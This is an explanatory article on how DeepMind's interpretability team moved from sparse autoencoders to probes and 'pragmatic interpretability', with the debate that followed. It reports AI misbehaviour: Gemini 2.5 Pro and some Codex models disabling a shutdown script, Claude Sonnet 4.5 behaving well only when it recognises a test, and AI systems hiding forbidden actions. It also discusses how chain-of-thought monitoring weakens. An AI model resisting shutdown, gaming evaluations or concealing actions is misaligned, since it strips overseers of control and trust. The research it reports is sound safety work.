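
The team has aimed to make AI safer since at least 2023, but its idea of how to do that has changed. Until 2025 it mainly hoped to reverse-engineer models in depth. It now chooses a specific safety problem, tries the simplest method first and measures success on a concrete task, an approach it calls pragmatic interpretability.

| Date | Stated purpose | Stated by |
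|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Detecting misaligned reasoning by examining what happens inside a model | The Alignment team |
| 2024 | Enabling both frontier safety and alignment | Shah and colleagues |
| December 2025 | Directly solving problems that affect whether AGI goes well | The interpretability team |
| July 2026 | Understanding models scientifically and using that knowledge to make them safer | Shah and Farquhar |

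Descriptions of the team's purpose are broad enough to cover almost any interpretability research, so its working goals show the change more clearly. In April 2024 the team listed its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and doing more basic science on them. Shah and Farquhar reported that by July 2026 the team had moved most of its effort to other topics.

The team's name has also become less specific. Its series of posts on the forum LessWrong was titled *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates* in December 2025 and *GDM Interp Progress Updates* by June 2026. However, in June 2026 Nanda's *About Me* page still described the team's job as trying to reverse-engineer what a trained network has learned. He may not have updated the page, since he is listed first on the post that announced the change.

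### Sparse autoencoders

SAEs were a response to superposition, which can leave several concepts mixed in a single activation. An SAE is a second network that tries to separate them. It has a large dictionary of directions, called latents, and it rewrites each set of activations x in two steps:

1. The encoder decides how strongly each latent is present: f = σ(Wx + b), where σ sets most of the values to zero.
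2. The decoder adds up the active latents to give an approximation of the original: x̂ = Vf + c.

Training adjusts W, b, V and c to reduce a loss with two parts:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (number of active latents)

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards sparsity, meaning few latents are active at once. With λ = 0.1, a description that uses 20 latents and has an error of 1 has a total loss of 3. A more accurate description with 60 latents and an error of 0.2 has a total loss of 6.2, so training pushes the model towards the shorter one. Researchers hope that short descriptions will use latents that people can recognise as concepts.

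Much of the team's work in 2024 improved this trade-off. Early SAEs were trained with a penalty on the strength of active latents, which made them underestimate that strength. The team's Gated SAEs separated the decision about whether a latent is active from the estimate of its strength. Its JumpReLU SAEs gave each latent a threshold, setting values below it to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. The team then released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models.

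The team could not easily tell whether a better trade-off meant a better understanding of the model, because nobody has a list of the model's true concepts to compare with. The sparsity penalty could also hide problems. It depends only on how often latents are active on average, so two latents that each respond to 10 per cent of tokens receive the same penalty as one that responds to 19 per cent and one that responds to 1 per cent. The SAEs did develop latents that were active very often and seemed to have no clear meaning. The team could largely remove them by adding an extra penalty on high frequencies, with a small loss of accuracy, but that did not show that SAEs were useful for safety.

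### The comparison with probes

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested SAEs on a practical problem, detecting that a user wants help with something harmful. The competing method was a linear probe, a much simpler classifier. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Researchers train the probe's weights on prompts labelled "harmful" or "harmless". The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation.

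The researchers expected the linear probe to do well on familiar prompts, because it learns directly from the labels. They thought an SAE might do better on unfamiliar ones, because a classifier limited to a few recognisable concepts should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

They used layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model, with 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 of unfamiliar kinds. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, tricks for getting round a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text but asked only for something like a word count. The unfamiliar set used different jailbreaks and harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

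The researchers measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

| Classifier | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | Over 0.999 |
| Linear probe on Gemma Scope's reconstruction | 0.0018 lower | 0.048 lower |
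| Linear probe on the reconstruction after extra SAE training on chats | 0.0024 lower | 0.039 lower |
| About 20 SAE latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| One SAE latent | Could not fit the training data | Worse than the linear probe |

The SAE classifiers did worst, relative to the linear probe, on the prompts where the team had expected them to have an advantage. The two reconstruction rows also show that the SAEs were discarding relevant information. A drop of 0.048 means putting roughly one pair of prompts in 20 in the wrong order, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for the probe on the original activations.

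Smith and colleagues could not tell why this happened. The model may not represent harmful intent as a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. Or the SAEs may have failed to learn the right concepts, or may have represented misleading patterns just as well as useful ones. They were no longer sure that a good SAE should do best on this test.

One task was therefore weak evidence, and the team said this result alone would not have changed its direction. But other studies had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simple alternatives across many datasets and found that SAE-based classifiers rarely did better. Other researchers had reported disappointing results from using SAEs to steer models and to make them forget dangerous knowledge. The team argued that if SAEs were a major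 advance, it should not have been so hard to find cases where they beat simpler methods.

SAEs did help the researchers find flaws in the data. While preparing the experiment, they noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by learning punctuation. They corrected this and other formatting differences. The corrections probably helped the linear probe too, making the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found such flaws with simpler methods as well.

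The team later came to see SAEs as good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. In one MATS project, scholars used SAEs to find latents that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. Turning these latents up or down could make the model invent an answer or decline to give one. When researchers already know what they want to detect, the team recommends building a dataset for it instead of using SAEs.

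### Why the team changed course

The SAE results were part of a wider disappointment. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, the Google DeepMind team wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach. SAEs left errors that showed no sign of disappearing. Networks also compensate when researchers remove a component, which makes it hard to measure what the component did. And modern models write long chains of reasoning and use tools over many steps, which leaves much more behaviour to explain than a single prediction does.

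At the same time, models had started to do things that safety researchers could previously only speculate about. The team's main example was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Its score of 0 per cent for misaligned behaviour on a set of tests was therefore less reassuring than it looked.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with this using a steering vector. They found a direction associated with being tested by taking the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, then subtracted that direction while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The vector might also have contained concepts related to misalignment, so that changing it caused the bad behaviour directly, but the DeepMind team thought this unlikely. SAEs did no better than the vector made from this one pair of prompts.

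The example also shows what the team means by a proxy task. The final aim is to evaluate future models reliably, which nobody can test yet. A more specific goal is to stop models acting differently when they recognise a test, and the proxy task is to do this with a current model. If success on the task wouldn't be convincing evidence of progress towards the real goal, the team changes the task. For example, a lie detector could get a perfect score by spotting models that write "I should lie now" and still miss a model that deceives people more carefully.

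This approach covers more than mechanistic interpretability. The Google DeepMind team used to work on understanding models through their internals. It now also accepts projects that use internals without explaining them, as a probe does, or that explain behaviour without looking at internals. For open-ended research, it tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising, then looks for a task that could show the idea is right.

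### Pragmatic interpretability in practice

The clearest practical result is the use of probes in Gemini to guard against misuse. The near-perfect score on Gemma 2 had suggested that probes could be effective and need little compute, but a test on a few thousand prompts cannot show whether a probe will wrongly flag one harmless prompt in a million. A working system also needed many more people than the research did. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) acknowledges 15 people from Gemini Introspection, a Google group that worked with the researchers to add probes to Gemini. That is about twice as many people as the interpretability team has.

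Another project investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down, which looked like self-preservation. In the test, the model solved a series of maths problems and learned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did, even when it was instructed to allow the shutdown.

The team began by reading Gemini's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. The model seemed confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. They ended the investigation there, without examining its activations. The explanation may not apply to other models. Palisade, an AI safety research organisation, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer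 instruction.

The team also looked through transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's training for strange behaviour. It found some signs that the model had detected it was being tested, and some apparent frustration, including the remark "My trust in reality is fading".

The team still releases SAEs. On 22 December 2025, three weeks after explaining its change of strategy, it announced Gemma Scope 2, which gives outside researchers SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. The release also includes skip-transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation instead of just rewriting its activations.

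The methods that worked on Gemini depend partly on models writing their reasoning in a form people can read. Shah and Farquhar argue that this is safest to rely on for difficult tasks, because a model that needs a chain of thought to solve a problem must put useful information in it. New kinds of model may not write out their reasoning this way. A text diffusion model, for example, repeatedly revises a whole block of text instead of writing one token after another, and could do more of its reasoning in a form people can't read. Researchers at DeepMind developed a measure called opaque serial depth, roughly how much step-by-step computation a model can do without producing anything readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* applied these ideas to a diffusion model and was meant to set a standard way to check such designs. Preparing for models whose reasoning people can't read is now one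 of the interpretability team's key goals.

### Should the team have kept its original ambition?

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, replied to the change of strategy within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that full understanding is worth pursuing because it shows why a safety method works, and therefore when it might stop working. Without it, researchers are like programmers who change settings until the software runs and don't know what will break it again.

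Gao also thought researchers could measure their progress in ambitious research. They can replace a network's activations with values predicted from their explanation, or remove everything outside a proposed circuit, and measure how much performance drops. His main evidence was a method for training models with few connections. The 2022 study of GPT-2's grammatical task had found a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. With the new method, researchers explained behaviour of similar complexity using about six channels and neurons. However, the method trains new models that are easier to understand, and researchers have not yet used it to explain an existing one.

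One commenter answered that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in their head. Even answering a single question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that changed the answer. The commenter found it hard to see how ambitious research would differ from pragmatic interpretability if it aimed only to give more reliable answers. The commenter still wanted ambitious research to continue, partly because it may apply better to future systems that are very different from current ones.

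Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to the way the team chooses projects. He argued that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. In his view, researchers who must explain in advance how their projects will help may never start the most valuable ones. Shah replied that most progress comes from smaller improvements, and that these could substantially reduce the risk from AI.

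The team partly agrees with Ngo. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven research to do, and they want part of the field to continue with it. They also say that a proxy task can test understanding directly. For example, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to find it. This answers the worry that tasks must be narrow, but not Ngo's worry about discoveries that nobody knows how to test yet.

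More recently, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, the company McGrath co-founded, challenged the evidence that reverse-engineering is so difficult. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argued that most individual neurons are understandable without an SAE. He estimated that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

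Cammarata thinks earlier researchers mistook related meanings for unrelated ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He acknowledges that the figures depend on what counts as one job and how much weight to give weak activations. If he is broadly right, researchers can study neurons directly and have less need for SAEs, which would make ambitious interpretability more promising than the team thought in 2025. But knowing what each neuron responds to still falls far short of explaining how billions of connections produce a decision.

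Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped find hidden behaviour. The team's preference for probes still makes sense when good labels are available, but neurons could be useful without them.

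### Anthropic makes a similar change

Anthropic's interpretability team announced on 3 December 2026 that its priorities had also shifted over the past year. Its main focus had been a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully. It now concentrates more on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*), while continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

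One reason is that AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. Anthropic needs to find out why, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time. Another reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

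Anthropic's decision supports DeepMind's, but the two teams did not reach their conclusions independently. Lindsey had commented on a draft of DeepMind's strategy post, and the post used his team's work as its main example. He relied less on proxy tasks than DeepMind did, because he found them useful for checking final results but not for guiding the research.

The decline in readable reasoning may also change which method is simplest. In 2025 the DeepMind team could explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading what the model wrote. If the model had done the same reasoning without writing it out, the researchers would probably have had to start with its activations.
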